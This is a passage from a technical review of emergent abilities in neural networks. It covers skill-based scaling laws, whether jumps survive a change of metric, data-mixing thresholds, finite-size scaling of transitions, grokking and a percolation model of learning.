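The first few skills produce visible steps in the total loss. By the hundredth, each step is too small to see, although the loss on that skill still falls from its full value to zero. After n skills, learning the next one removes about α/n of the remaining loss and adds about (α+1)/n of the time already spent. The slope on logarithmic axes is minus the ratio of these two fractions, so the loss falls as $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, or $T^{-0.375}$ here.

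The curve is even smoother when one skill starts rising before the previous one has finished. In Nam and colleagues' model, with a starting strength of 0.001, the first skill reaches 90% before the second reaches 10%, but the fourth is still rising when the fifth begins.

The other exponents depend on which resource is scarce. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size, and the loss falls with exponent α. If every skill needs a fixed number of examples, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), the same as for time. Nam and colleagues derived the exponents for time, data and network size from their model. They also derived an exponent of α/(α+2) for compute, defined as training time multiplied by network size, assuming the best split between the two.

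A smooth total loss therefore doesn't show whether single skills are learned abruptly. Nam and colleagues point out that the single-weight model, in which every skill starts to improve at once, has the same scaling exponents. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) makes the more general point that step-like drops can add up to any learning curve that only falls, and that they produce a power law when the correlations in the data follow one.

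Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a parity task with 500 skills and α = 0.4, using networks with one hidden layer. The cross-entropy on each skill stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different skills, while the average fell smoothly as a power law. The theory was less accurate about the exponents. For training time, it predicted 0.29, but the networks gave about 0.45. The time to learn a skill of frequency $p$ grew as $p^{-0.81}$ instead of $p^{-1}$, so the networks learned the rarer skills sooner than expected. Correcting for this in the theory raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35, which explains only part of the gap.

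### Proofs for trained networks

Both models assume that skills don't interfere, which may not hold in a network where any neuron could serve any skill. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption for a class of two-layer networks in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Their teacher network has P hidden neurons, each responding to one direction in input space. The directions are perpendicular, and neuron p contributes to the output with weight $a_p$. Learning one direction corresponds to learning one skill.

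Consider one student neuron and one direction, with a fourth-degree polynomial as the activation function. While the squared overlap u between them is small, it follows approximately

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 8a\,u^2, \qquad u(t) = \frac{u(0)}{1-t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{8a\,u(0)}.$$

In Nam and colleagues' model, R initially grows at a fixed percentage rate. Here the percentage rises with u, so the wait is longer and the final rise is more sudden. With 10,000 input dimensions, a random starting direction has a squared overlap of about 0.0001. This has only doubled halfway to T, and it reaches 0.001 at 90% of T and 0.01 at 99%. Soon afterwards, the neuron lines up almost perfectly with its direction.

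Ren and colleagues proved that this happens for many directions in one training run, with both layers trained together and a new random example at every step. With high probability, the student has learned almost nothing of a direction shortly before its predicted time and almost all of it shortly after. This transition is short compared with the time that precedes it. The neurons barely affect each other while they are small. Once a neuron matches a direction, that direction no longer contributes to the error and stops attracting the other neurons.

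Learning direction p lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $a_p^2$, after a time proportional to $1/a_p$. If $a_p$ falls as $p^{-\beta}$ with β above ½, the total loss falls as

$$t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$$

until the student runs out of neurons. For β = 0.8 the exponent is 0.75. In a simulation with 2,048 input dimensions and 1,024 teacher neurons, the separate drops did merge into a smooth curve. Its best slope against compute was slightly steeper than the predicted 1/3.

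The theorem applies to random Gaussian inputs, perpendicular directions and very small starting weights. It also requires far fewer teacher neurons, relative to the input dimension, than the simulation used. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) studies two-layer networks on tasks with a hierarchy of features, and it too traces the plateaus and the power law to a single mechanism.

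Other accounts of learning predict different exponents for the same frequencies. In the Domino model of *Physics of Skill Learning*, skills are learned one after another, so the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time, and the exponents for time and network size are both α. With α = 0.6, the exponent for time is 0.6 instead of 0.375. The paper finds that equal exponents match published scaling laws better, but doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes those laws.

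Some power laws may arise without separate drops. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions, so features share neurons. Networks without sharing learned features one after another, and the power-law exponent depended on the data. With sharing, the exponent was close to 1 regardless of how often each feature appeared, and learning was up to ten times faster. If large language models share neurons in this way, as Chen and colleagues suggest, learning skills one by one may contribute little to their smooth loss curves.

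### Single tokens in language models

Michaud and colleagues also looked for separate drops in Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). They measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. The average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, though the largest model didn't fit the trend.

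The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the more gradual improvement as a sign that predicting most tokens requires several quanta, though they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

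They also tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08. This is a weak test, because the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the parity task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

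More recently, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split the loss of language models by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss, according to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026).

If the quanta account is right, performance on a benchmark improves gradually when its questions need skills spread widely across the order in which models learn them, and suddenly when the questions need one skill or several learned close together.

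## Does the jump survive a change of measure?

Schaeffer and colleagues test a sudden ability by rescoring the same models with a different measure. If the suddenness disappears, they attribute it to the original score. Their critics use the test in reverse and treat a transition that remains under a continuous measure as real. A short proof justifies the test for true jumps. But trained networks mostly produce steep changes, and for these the result depends on which measures one allows.

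### Rescaling a curve

Let A(s) be the score when the control variable is set to s, and let φ be a continuous, strictly increasing function, such as the square root. Plotting φ(A(s)) instead of A(s) rescales the vertical axis, and the rescaled curve jumps exactly where the original does.

Where A is continuous, a small enough change in s changes A only slightly, and because φ is continuous, φ(A) also changes only slightly. Where A jumps, it is close to some number a just below the threshold and close to a different number b just above it. The rescaled curve is then close to φ(a) just below the threshold and φ(b) just above it, and these differ because φ is strictly increasing. The same argument works for a strictly decreasing φ, with the direction of the jump reversed, which covers the step from loss to probability, p = exp(−loss).

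In the binary perceptron, the error of a randomly chosen survivor drops from about 0.26 to 0 at the threshold. The squared error drops from 0.07 to 0, and the square root of the error from 0.51 to 0. The size of the gap depends on φ, but the gap remains for any φ that is continuous and strictly increasing. A discontinuous φ, such as the cutoff "error below 0.1", can turn a smooth curve into a jump, and a φ that stays constant over a range of errors can hide a jump.

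The result says almost nothing about how steep a continuous curve is. Take a score x that climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, and rescale it with

$$\varphi_k(x) = \frac{x^k}{x^k + (1-x)^k}.$$

This function is continuous and strictly increasing for every positive k. With k = 1 it leaves the line unchanged, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes up 80% of the horizontal axis. With k = 10 the rise takes up 11%, and with k = 100 about 1%.

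Rescaling can also make a steep curve gentle. Any continuous curve that always rises becomes a straight line if φ is the curve's own inverse. For Nam and colleagues' multilinear skills, the log-odds of the skill strength do this:

$$\ln\frac{R(t)}{S-R(t)} = \ln\frac{R(0)}{S-R(0)} + 2\eta p S t.$$

With S = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the log-odds at times 1 to 5 are −4.9, −2.9, −0.9, 1.1 and 3.1. The plateau and the steep fall disappear, although the network and the times are the same.

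With only a few points, as in most published curves, rescaling can change whether progress seems to speed up. In the three-digit addition results quoted earlier, accuracy was 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. For each tenfold increase in size, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points between the first two models and 64 between the last two. In log-odds, the gains are 6.4 and 3.4, so progress slows down on that scale.

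Most changes of metric aren't rescalings. φ acts on the curve after averaging, whereas a new metric rescores every answer before averaging. Two models with the same token accuracy of 0.9 can have exact-match scores of 12% and 51%, depending on how their errors cluster, so no function converts token accuracy into exact match. The proof therefore doesn't cover a switch from exact match to edit distance, or from training loss to test error. In Cui and colleagues' attention layer, the test error jumps at a point where the training loss has only a kink.

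### Which measure deserves priority?

Gradient descent reduces the training loss directly, so the loss wasn't chosen to make a curve look sudden or smooth, and it contains no cutoff. But it averages over all the training text, where a change in one ability can disappear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an example from language models that learn to continue repeated sequences. Researchers subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th, to measure how much a model's predictions improve with more preceding text. This difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the total loss showed only a small bump. Both measures are continuous and are computed from the same per-token losses.

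The log-probability of the right answer is the same kind of loss, restricted to the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* argues that it measures the wrong thing for multiple-choice questions, because right and wrong options can become more probable together. If the right option goes from 0.001 to 0.01 and a wrong one from 0.002 to 0.02, the log-probability of the right option improves by 2.3, but the wrong one is still twice as probable. The paper cites an earlier study in which the loss on right options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks, but the loss on wrong options fell too, and the two began to separate only at the end of training. Learning what answers look like may be a step towards choosing between them, but it isn't yet the ability the test is meant to measure.

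Edit distance has the practical advantage that it can be computed from the model's written answers alone, without its probabilities. But it gives credit for the superficial gains described earlier, such as getting the length of the answer right, and exact match doesn't. A person who needs the correct total on an invoice gains nothing from four correct digits out of five, so the steep exact-match curve accurately shows how useful the model is to them.

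The right measure therefore depends on the question. Exact match is suited to finding out when an ability becomes useful. The best candidate for testing whether the network itself changed abruptly is the loss on the task's own answers, compared with the loss on any wrong options the task provides. This loss has no cutoff, and unrelated text can't dilute it.

### A threshold in the pre-training loss

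*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* also ran the test on language models. The researchers trained networks with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved copies about every 43 billion tokens and tested them on 12 tasks. They plotted performance against pre-training loss (the average loss on the training text) instead of model size. The points from all three networks fell on the same curves.

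On eight tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. These four were exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and a set of school maths problems in both languages. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the same four tasks.

They then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability of the right option began to rise only after the loss had passed the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

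The paper makes the same objection to the BIG-Bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. If their Brier scores are averages over the options, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks they plotted, and only the largest model does better. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly while still doing worse than guessing. This depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the score.

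The threshold is a bend in the curve, not a jump. Below a loss of 2.2, performance "gradually climbs", in the paper's words. The paper's formula sets performance relative to chance at zero when the loss is above the threshold and lets it rise as the loss falls below it, but doesn't require a jump at the threshold.

A truly flat stretch would still be informative, because rescaling can't turn a constant into a rising curve. But no test can show that a score is exactly constant. The researchers used 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,346 C-Eval questions, which give standard errors of about 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points near 25%. A defender of the metric account can therefore say that performance was already rising, but too slowly to detect.

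The defender can also point out that the paper did not rescore the maths problems. Those answers count as right only if the final result is correct after several steps of written reasoning, so exact match could explain much of the threshold there. It can't explain the threshold on the exam questions as easily, and the better reply there is that a question may need several pieces of knowledge at once. As with the composite loss, a continuous score can then stay at the level of guessing while each piece improves smoothly. With this reply, the defender gives up the claim that the scoring rule causes the threshold, but doesn't have to accept a jump.

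### Invented biographies in web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report another steep transition in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed short biographies of them into ordinary web text. The mixing ratio r is the biographies' share of the training data. To test what a network had memorised, they gave it the beginning of a sentence about one of these facts and counted the answer as right only if every token matched.

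With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, they trained networks with 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was lower when r was larger. They also varied r for networks with 70 million parameters, with three runs at each value:

| Mixing ratio r | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
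| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Guessing gives about 0.4% accuracy. The curve leaves that level somewhere between 0.20 and 0.30 and then climbs steadily, so this is at most a steep change. A sharper change appeared when they trained a network with 410 million parameters on only some of 1.28 million biographies. They kept r fixed, so each remaining biography came up more often. Accuracy over the full set was 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the biographies and close to zero at 62.5%, the next fraction they tested.

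Longer training hardly helped when r was low. At r = 0.2, a network with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. The number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy grew at least exponentially with 1/r.

Exact-match scoring partly shapes these curves. In one run at r = 0.4, the network got 51% of majors right but only 17% of birth dates, which count as correct only if the day, month and year are all right. But Gu and colleagues report that the transitions also appear in the validation loss, a continuous measure, so exact match can't be the whole explanation.

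They explain the transitions by limited capacity. Suppose a network can store M bits and uses them where they lower the total loss most. If each fact comes up in a share p of the biography data, a bit spent on facts lowers the total loss by rp. If the loss on web text follows a power law, $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, the next bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$, which shrinks as the network grows. The two gains are equal at

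$$M_0 = \left(\frac{A\alpha(1-r)}{rp}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

Gu and colleagues prove that the best possible network learns none of the facts if its capacity is below M₀, and all of them if it is above M₀ + H, where H is the total number of bits in the facts. Their theorem doesn't describe the range in between, but by the same reasoning, every bit beyond M₀ goes into facts until the network has stored them all. The loss on facts therefore falls in a straight line from the level of guessing to its minimum. With a power-law loss on web text, the best allocation changes continuously with both M and r, although the paper's abstract says that it can change discontinuously.

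The ramp can look like a jump because it is narrow. The four attributes other than the birth date carry about 31 bits per person, judging by the chance of guessing them, or roughly 10 million bits for 320,000 people. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that networks store about two bits per parameter, so these facts take up about 5 million parameters. A ramp that wide could easily fall between two neighbouring network sizes.

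For networks with 70 million parameters, the same estimate gives a rise that spans only 0.02 to 0.03 in r. The measured rise spans more than 0.2, perhaps because real training doesn't reach the best allocation. The theory predicts more accurately how the threshold changes with network size. It says the frequency a fact needs should fall as a power of size with an exponent of α + 1, which is 1.28 given the measured α, and the experiments gave 1.15.

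This transition would not be visible in the total loss. At M₀, a bit lowers the total loss by the same amount in either use, so the slope of the curve doesn't change. The loss on facts alone bends sharply there. A defender of the metric account therefore has to accept that the scoring rule isn't the main cause of these transitions, but can still say that nothing jumps in the theory or the data.

### Several statistics that break together

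In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it five times, for 600 epochs each (the paper also calls them steps). At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split the text into words, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

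Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics changed together. The average length of correct words began to rise rapidly from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The training and validation losses stayed smooth.

Hong and Hong argue that Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to them, because their measures are continuous and several independent ones break at the same time. However, all of these statistics start by sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word is correct only if all its letters are, which is exact match applied to words. This rule also affects the average length of the correct words, since long words have more letters to get wrong. Suppose the network attempts words of one to five letters equally often and gets each letter right with probability p. The correct words then average 1.4 letters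 at p = 0.3 and 2.6 at p = 0.8.

Among its settings, the paper also lists greedy decoding, in which the program always writes the most likely character. A tiny change in the probabilities can then change the text.

The measures aren't independent either. The main one is the index of dispersion, which is the variance of a set of counts divided by their mean. Hong and Hong counted the correct words in each 21-word block of text. Rare events scattered at random follow a Poisson distribution, which has an index of 1. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words did the opposite. Hong and Hong interpret the low values for correct words as a sign of regular, structured usage.

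But a block of 21 words can't contain more than 21 correct ones. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21q and variance 21q(1−q). The index is then 1−q for correct words and q for incorrect words. As q rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the index falls from 0.95 to 0.05 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.95 for incorrect ones, even though there is no regularity in how the words are arranged. The paper's second main measure, the KL divergence between the counts and a Poisson distribution, would also depend only on q, so the two measures would have to move together.

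Around epochs 230 to 250, the index for correct words moved back towards 1 before settling at a lower value, a reversal that the simple calculation with a smooth rise in q doesn't predict. Even so, a break that takes 20 epochs is a steep change, not a jump. Hong and Hong stress that the break is visible on a linear axis of training time as well as a logarithmic one. The rescaling proof also applies to the horizontal axis, so choosing a linear or logarithmic axis can't create or remove a jump.

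The smooth loss is the strongest argument that the metric made the jump in this case. In Shakespeare, nearly every character belongs to a word, so a sudden switch from fragments to words should have lowered the loss noticeably.

### Which of the solvable models pass?

For each model, the table compares the score that looks sudden with a continuous loss on the same task.

| Model | Is the loss on the task sudden too? | Is there a true jump in the large-size limit? |
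|---|---|---|
| Smooth token accuracy scored by exact match | No | No |
| Binary perceptron | Yes, and under every rescaling | Yes |
| Product of subskills inside the network | Yes | No |
| Multilinear skills | Yes | No |

The jump in exact match disappears when the score is put on a logarithmic scale. For a 20-token answer, the negative logarithm of the exact-match probability is 20 times the loss per token. In the invented family of models used earlier, this quantity falls from 13.9 to 4.5, 2.1 and 0.2 as the models grow. Most of that improvement comes early, whereas exact match improves mostly at the end.

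The binary perceptron passes this test because its error jumps. Products inside the network also pass, although nothing in them jumps, because nobody could in practice use the rescaling that would reveal the progress during the flat stretch of the loss. In the earlier example with ten subskills and 100 possible answers, that rescaling subtracts the chance of a lucky guess and then takes the logarithm. At a subskill accuracy of 0.3, the network is right about 1.0006% of the time instead of 1%. A tester who marks answers right or wrong would need nearly 300 million questions before that difference was as large as the standard error.

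Multilinear skills also pass, since their squared error plateaus and then falls steeply. They would fail if the tester measured the log-odds of the skill strength instead. Passing therefore shows that the scoring rule alone didn't produce the suddenness, but it can't distinguish a rounded jump from an ordinary steep change.

Even the binary perceptron's jump survives every rescaling only in the limit of infinite size. With a finite number of weights, the average error falls over a range of α, and some rescaling would make that fall look gradual. The same rescaling would still leave a much larger perceptron's curve steep.

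## Does the transition narrow as the system grows?

The second proposed signature of a true jump is that the transition gets narrower in larger systems. To test for this, an experimenter measures the transition at several system sizes and checks whether its width shrinks towards zero. Physicists call this method finite-size scaling.

### One curve for every size

The cold magnet described earlier is the simplest case. Its magnetisation is tanh(Nh), so plotting it against Nh instead of the field h gives the same curve for every magnet size N. The magnetisation goes from 10% to 90% of the way between −1 and +1 over a field range of width 2.2/N.

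The general form is

$$A(s,N) \approx F\left((s-s_c)\,N^{1/\nu}\right).$$

Here A is the score, s is the control variable, N is the system size, and s_c is the threshold in the limit of infinite size. The function F is the same for every size, and the positive exponent ν sets how fast the transition narrows. If F goes from 10% to 90% over a stretch w of its argument, the transition width is $wN^{-1/\nu}$. The magnet has s_c = 0 and ν = 1. With ν = 2, the system must be four times as large to halve the width.

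A perceptron without a teacher gives a second example. Take one with N continuous weights and ask whether it can reproduce random labels on αN random inputs. A counting formula due to Thomas Cover gives the probability, which for large N is close to

$$\Phi\left((2-\alpha)\sqrt{N/\alpha}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With N = 100 and α = 1.9, the probability is 77%. With N = 10,000 it is practically 100% at α = 1.9, and falls to 76% only at α = 1.99. A hundred times as many weights bring the same probability ten times closer to the threshold of 2, so ν = 2, the value that *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron* derives. The relative width is 0.18 for the smaller perceptron and 0.018 for the larger.

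The comparison has to use the relative width, because the threshold can move. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) studies networks that process their inputs nonlinearly once the inputs are strong enough. The steepest slope of the curve grows as $N^{\alpha}$ (this α is an exponent, not a number of examples), but the threshold also moves towards zero, as $N^{-\beta}$. A curve squeezed towards zero gets steeper even if its shape stays the same. The paper therefore argues for a possible discontinuity on the grounds that α is larger than β.

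### Longer answers move the exact-match curve

For exact match with a power-law loss, the score is exp(−L(c/N)^a), where N is now the number of parameters and L the length of the answer. The model size at which the score reaches a level y is

$$N_y = c\left(\frac{L}{\ln(1/y)}\right)^{1/a}.$$

Dividing the size at 90% by the size at 10% removes both c and L:

$$\frac{N_{90}}{N_{10}} = \left(\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(10/9)}\right)^{1/a} \approx 21.85^{1/a}.$$

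The ratio is about 22 for a = 1 and about 480 for a = 0.5. In the invented family used earlier, with c equal to one billion and a = 0.5, exact match rises between 0.19 billion and 90 billion parameters on a one-token answer, and between 75 billion and 36 trillion on a 20-token answer. The two ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic axis.

If we treat the answer length $L$ as the size of the system and plot these curves against $N/L^{1/a}$, they collapse exactly onto one curve, even though nothing jumps at any length. A collapse is therefore not enough to establish a sharp transition. The relative width must also go to zero as the system grows.

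The calculation also limits how much of a published jump can be explained by exact-match scoring. To fit the three-digit addition scores quoted earlier, the exponent a must be about 0.78 between the first two models and 0.93 between the last two, for any L. The average loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of only 0.083, which would spread the rise over sixteen powers of ten. This comparison is rough because the average loss on text can't fall to zero. If the metric account is right about addition, the loss on the digits must fall far faster with size than the loss on ordinary text.

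### Narrowing that comes from a longer wait

Okawa and colleagues' toy model has nearly the same formula. When many subskills are needed and the chance q of acquiring one at each step is small, the probability of having all n after t steps is approximately $\exp(-n e^{-qt})$. The number of subskills n has taken the place of the answer length L. The difference is that the chance of lacking a subskill falls exponentially with time, whereas the loss per token fell as a power of model size. The time to reach a level y is then

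$$t_y \approx \frac{\ln n - \ln\ln(1/y)}{q}.$$

When the number of subskills n is large, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 3.08/q steps regardless of n. The constant 3.08 is ln 21.85, as before. The halfway point comes later as n grows, at (ln n + 0.37)/q steps, so the width of the rise divided by the halfway time shrinks roughly as 1/ln n. The exact formula gives a relative width of 3.2 for one subskill, 1.1 for ten and 0.62 for a hundred.

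The skill strength in Nam and colleagues' model narrows for a similar reason. It reaches a fraction y of its final value S at

$$t_y = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{S}{R(0)}-1\right)+\ln\frac{y}{1-y}}{2\eta p S}.$$

Here R(0) is the starting strength, η the learning rate and p the frequency of the skill. Subtracting the 10% time from the 90% time leaves 2 ln 9, or 4.39, in the numerator, and dividing by the 50% time gives

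$$\text{relative width} = \frac{4.39}{\ln\left(\frac{S}{R(0)}-1\right)}.$$

This is 0.96 when the skill starts at 1% of full strength and 0.48 when it starts at 0.01%. In both models, the transition narrows only because the wait before the rise gets longer.

### How fast a first-order jump sharpens

In the teacher–student perceptron with binary weights, we can estimate the transition's width by tracking how many students survive each new example. Near the threshold, an example eliminates about a quarter of the remaining students on average, but some eliminate almost none and others most. These differences add up like the steps of a random walk. After a number of examples proportional to d, the number of weights, the logarithm of the number of survivors varies between training sets by an amount proportional to √d. Some training sets therefore eliminate the last wrong student roughly √d examples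 earlier than others, out of about 1.25d, so the relative width is of order 1/√d. This argument is rough and doesn't give a reliable constant.

The same argument applies to Cui and colleagues' attention layer. Away from the threshold, the total training losses at the two minima differ by an amount proportional to d(α−α_c), and the random part of the difference is of order √d, so the transition's width in α should again shrink as 1/√d.

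The transition has been proved to narrow faster in a related problem, the symmetric binary perceptron. It has no teacher, and the task is to choose n weights of +1 or −1 so that each of αn random weighted sums lies within a fixed distance of zero. Altschuler (2022), in *Critical Window of The Symmetric Perceptron*, proved that the problem switches from solvable to unsolvable within a window of at most order log n constraints. *Distribution of the threshold for the symmetric perceptron* (2023) then proved that the window's width stays constant as n grows. The threshold is proportional to n, so the relative width is about 1/n. The window is this narrow because each constraint eliminates nearly the same share of the remaining candidates, so little random variation accumulates.

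A transition can be proved sharp without a useful bound on how fast it narrows. For random k-SAT, the problem of satisfying many random logical conditions at once, the general theorem bounds the relative width only by a multiple of 1/log log n, according to *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024). Increasing n from a thousand to a billion shrinks that bound by only about a third.

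Simulations of the teacher–student case don't easily settle the rate either. The exhaustive searches mentioned earlier stopped at 32 weights, where 1/√d is still 0.18. Larger perceptrons need a faster algorithm, and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four that solve the problem except, perhaps, between about 1.0 and 1.5 examples per weight, the range that contains the threshold. Near the threshold, an experiment would measure where the algorithm fails instead of where the data first determine the teacher.

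The widths in this table come from the formulas and estimates above, not from results in the papers.

| Model | What grows | Relative width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, power-law loss | Answer length L | Constant | 6.3 for a = 1 and 43 for a = 0.5, at any L |
| All n subskills needed | Number of subskills n | About 3.08/(ln n + 0.37) for large n | 3.2, 1.1 and 0.62 for n = 1, 10 and 100 |
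| Skill strength | Ratio S/R(0) | 4.39/ln(S/R(0) − 1) | 0.96 for a ratio of 100, 0.48 for 10,000 |
| Binary perceptron with teacher | Number of weights d | Of order 1/√d | Of order 0.1 for d = 100, 0.01 for d = 10,000 |

The transition narrows in three of the four models, but only the perceptron has a true jump, so narrowing alone doesn't identify a jump. The rate of narrowing is more informative. Halving the relative width requires four times as many weights in the perceptron, whereas in the subskill model it requires going from 100 subskills to about 15,000.

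Even fast narrowing doesn't prove that two solutions compete. In Ren and colleagues' networks, a neuron only leaves a plateau, yet its transition narrows faster than the perceptron's. The neuron's squared overlap with its target direction starts near 1/d, where d is the input dimension, and grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If the growth levels off in the usual way as the overlap approaches 1, the relative width of the transition in a single run is about 13/d. Averaging over many runs of a single neuron removes the narrowing, because learning times vary widely with the random start. At any d, the 75th percentile of these times is about 13 times the 25th.

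Whether the transition narrows depends on which quantity changes. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau in Nam and colleagues' model, but they don't affect how many examples are needed to determine the teacher in the perceptron. Adding subskills narrows Okawa and colleagues' curve in relative terms. Lengthening the answer leaves the relative width of the exact-match transition unchanged, as long as the loss per token follows a power law.

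### Finite-size tests on trained networks

Researchers have begun to run such tests on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later, and rather suddenly. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) varied the size of the task, given by a prime number p, and looked for the threshold with the Binder cumulant. This is computed from the values m of an order parameter over many runs:

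$$U_4 = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over runs. At a phase transition, curves of U₄ for different sizes cross at nearly the same point, so the crossing locates the threshold without any fitted exponent. With more closely spaced measurements, the spread of the crossings shrank from 0.057 to 0.019, and a statistical comparison strongly disfavoured a smooth crossover. The measurements did not settle the type of transition. On the coarse grid they leaned towards a continuous one, but on the finer grid the two largest primes showed negative values of U₄, which are more typical of a first-order jump.

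Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, show why the threshold is hard to locate at a single system size. They trained 30 networks to add numbers modulo 97. The total squared weight varied most between runs at epoch 118, but average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, and either epoch could be taken as the threshold. In an ordinary phase transition, these two markers should move closer together as the system grows.

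The method gives the textbook result in a simpler network, a linear teacher–student model. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) varied the training step size in this model. The Binder curves for several matrix sizes crossed at one critical step size and fell on a single curve after rescaling.

But a good collapse may fit more than one theory. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) measured the cross-entropy of networks of different sizes at different levels of test-time pruning. Two scaling formulas, for two kinds of continuous transition, collapsed the data about equally well. With the formula given earlier, the fitted ν was 8.1 in one setting and 11 in another. Halving the transition width would require a network about 270 times as large at ν = 8.1, and about 2,000 times as large at ν = 11. Few experiments cover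 such a range, so the transition would look almost equally wide at every size tested.

### Entities, properties and percolation

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, used the size of the task to predict when an ability appears. They trained small transformers on an invented language. A grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and a second set of rules determines which words may go together, just as in English "walk" can go with "man" but not with "telephone". The language has 900 entities (like "man") and 18,000 properties (like "tall" and "walk"), divided among ten classes. Each entity occurs with a random 15% of the properties in its class.

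The network had two layers and trained on a fresh batch of 128 sentences at every iteration. It learned to write sentences freely, to put scrambled sentences back in order, and to write sentences containing given words. All results are averages over three runs.

The network learned in three phases. It learned the grammar within about 100 iterations. At around 1,000, the share of sentences with a valid combination of subject, verb and object rose from almost zero to almost 100%, and the loss dropped at the same time. The score on descriptive sentences, which say that an entity has some property, stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes until about 10,000 iterations, then climbed to 30–35%. Memorising the pairs in the training data could have produced 20% at most, so the network must have inferred valid pairs it had never seen.

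To explain the third phase, Lubana and colleagues treat entities and properties as points, and draw a line between two points once the network has seen them together. If "man" has occurred with "tall" and "walk", and "lawyer" with "walk", a path leads from "lawyer" to "tall", and the network might infer that lawyers can be tall. With few lines the points form many small clusters. Past a threshold, one cluster takes in a sizeable share of all the points, as in Nayak and Varshney's percolation model of skills. For |E| entities and |K| properties, the threshold for the share of possible pairs is

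$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E|\,|K|}},$$

which corresponds to about $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ lines, or 4,025 here. If new lines appear at a steady rate, the iteration at which the third phase begins should be proportional to the square root of |K|.

They tested this by varying the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. Over that range, the theory predicts that the third phase starts later by a factor of 1.6. When they divided the number of iterations by $|K|^{0.5}$, the onset of improvement on descriptive sentences lined up across the languages. The exponent stayed at 0.5 when they doubled the number of entities.

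Unscrambling followed a different law, with an onset that lined up at an exponent of 1.5, or about 2 with twice as many entities. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for either value. Exact match and per-token accuracy, which gives credit for each word in the right place, both changed suddenly and lined up with the same exponent, so requiring a whole sentence to be right didn't create the transition. But other measures of the task gave different exponents. The rank the network gave to a valid property lined up at 0.5, and the log-likelihood of the right sentence lined up at 2.

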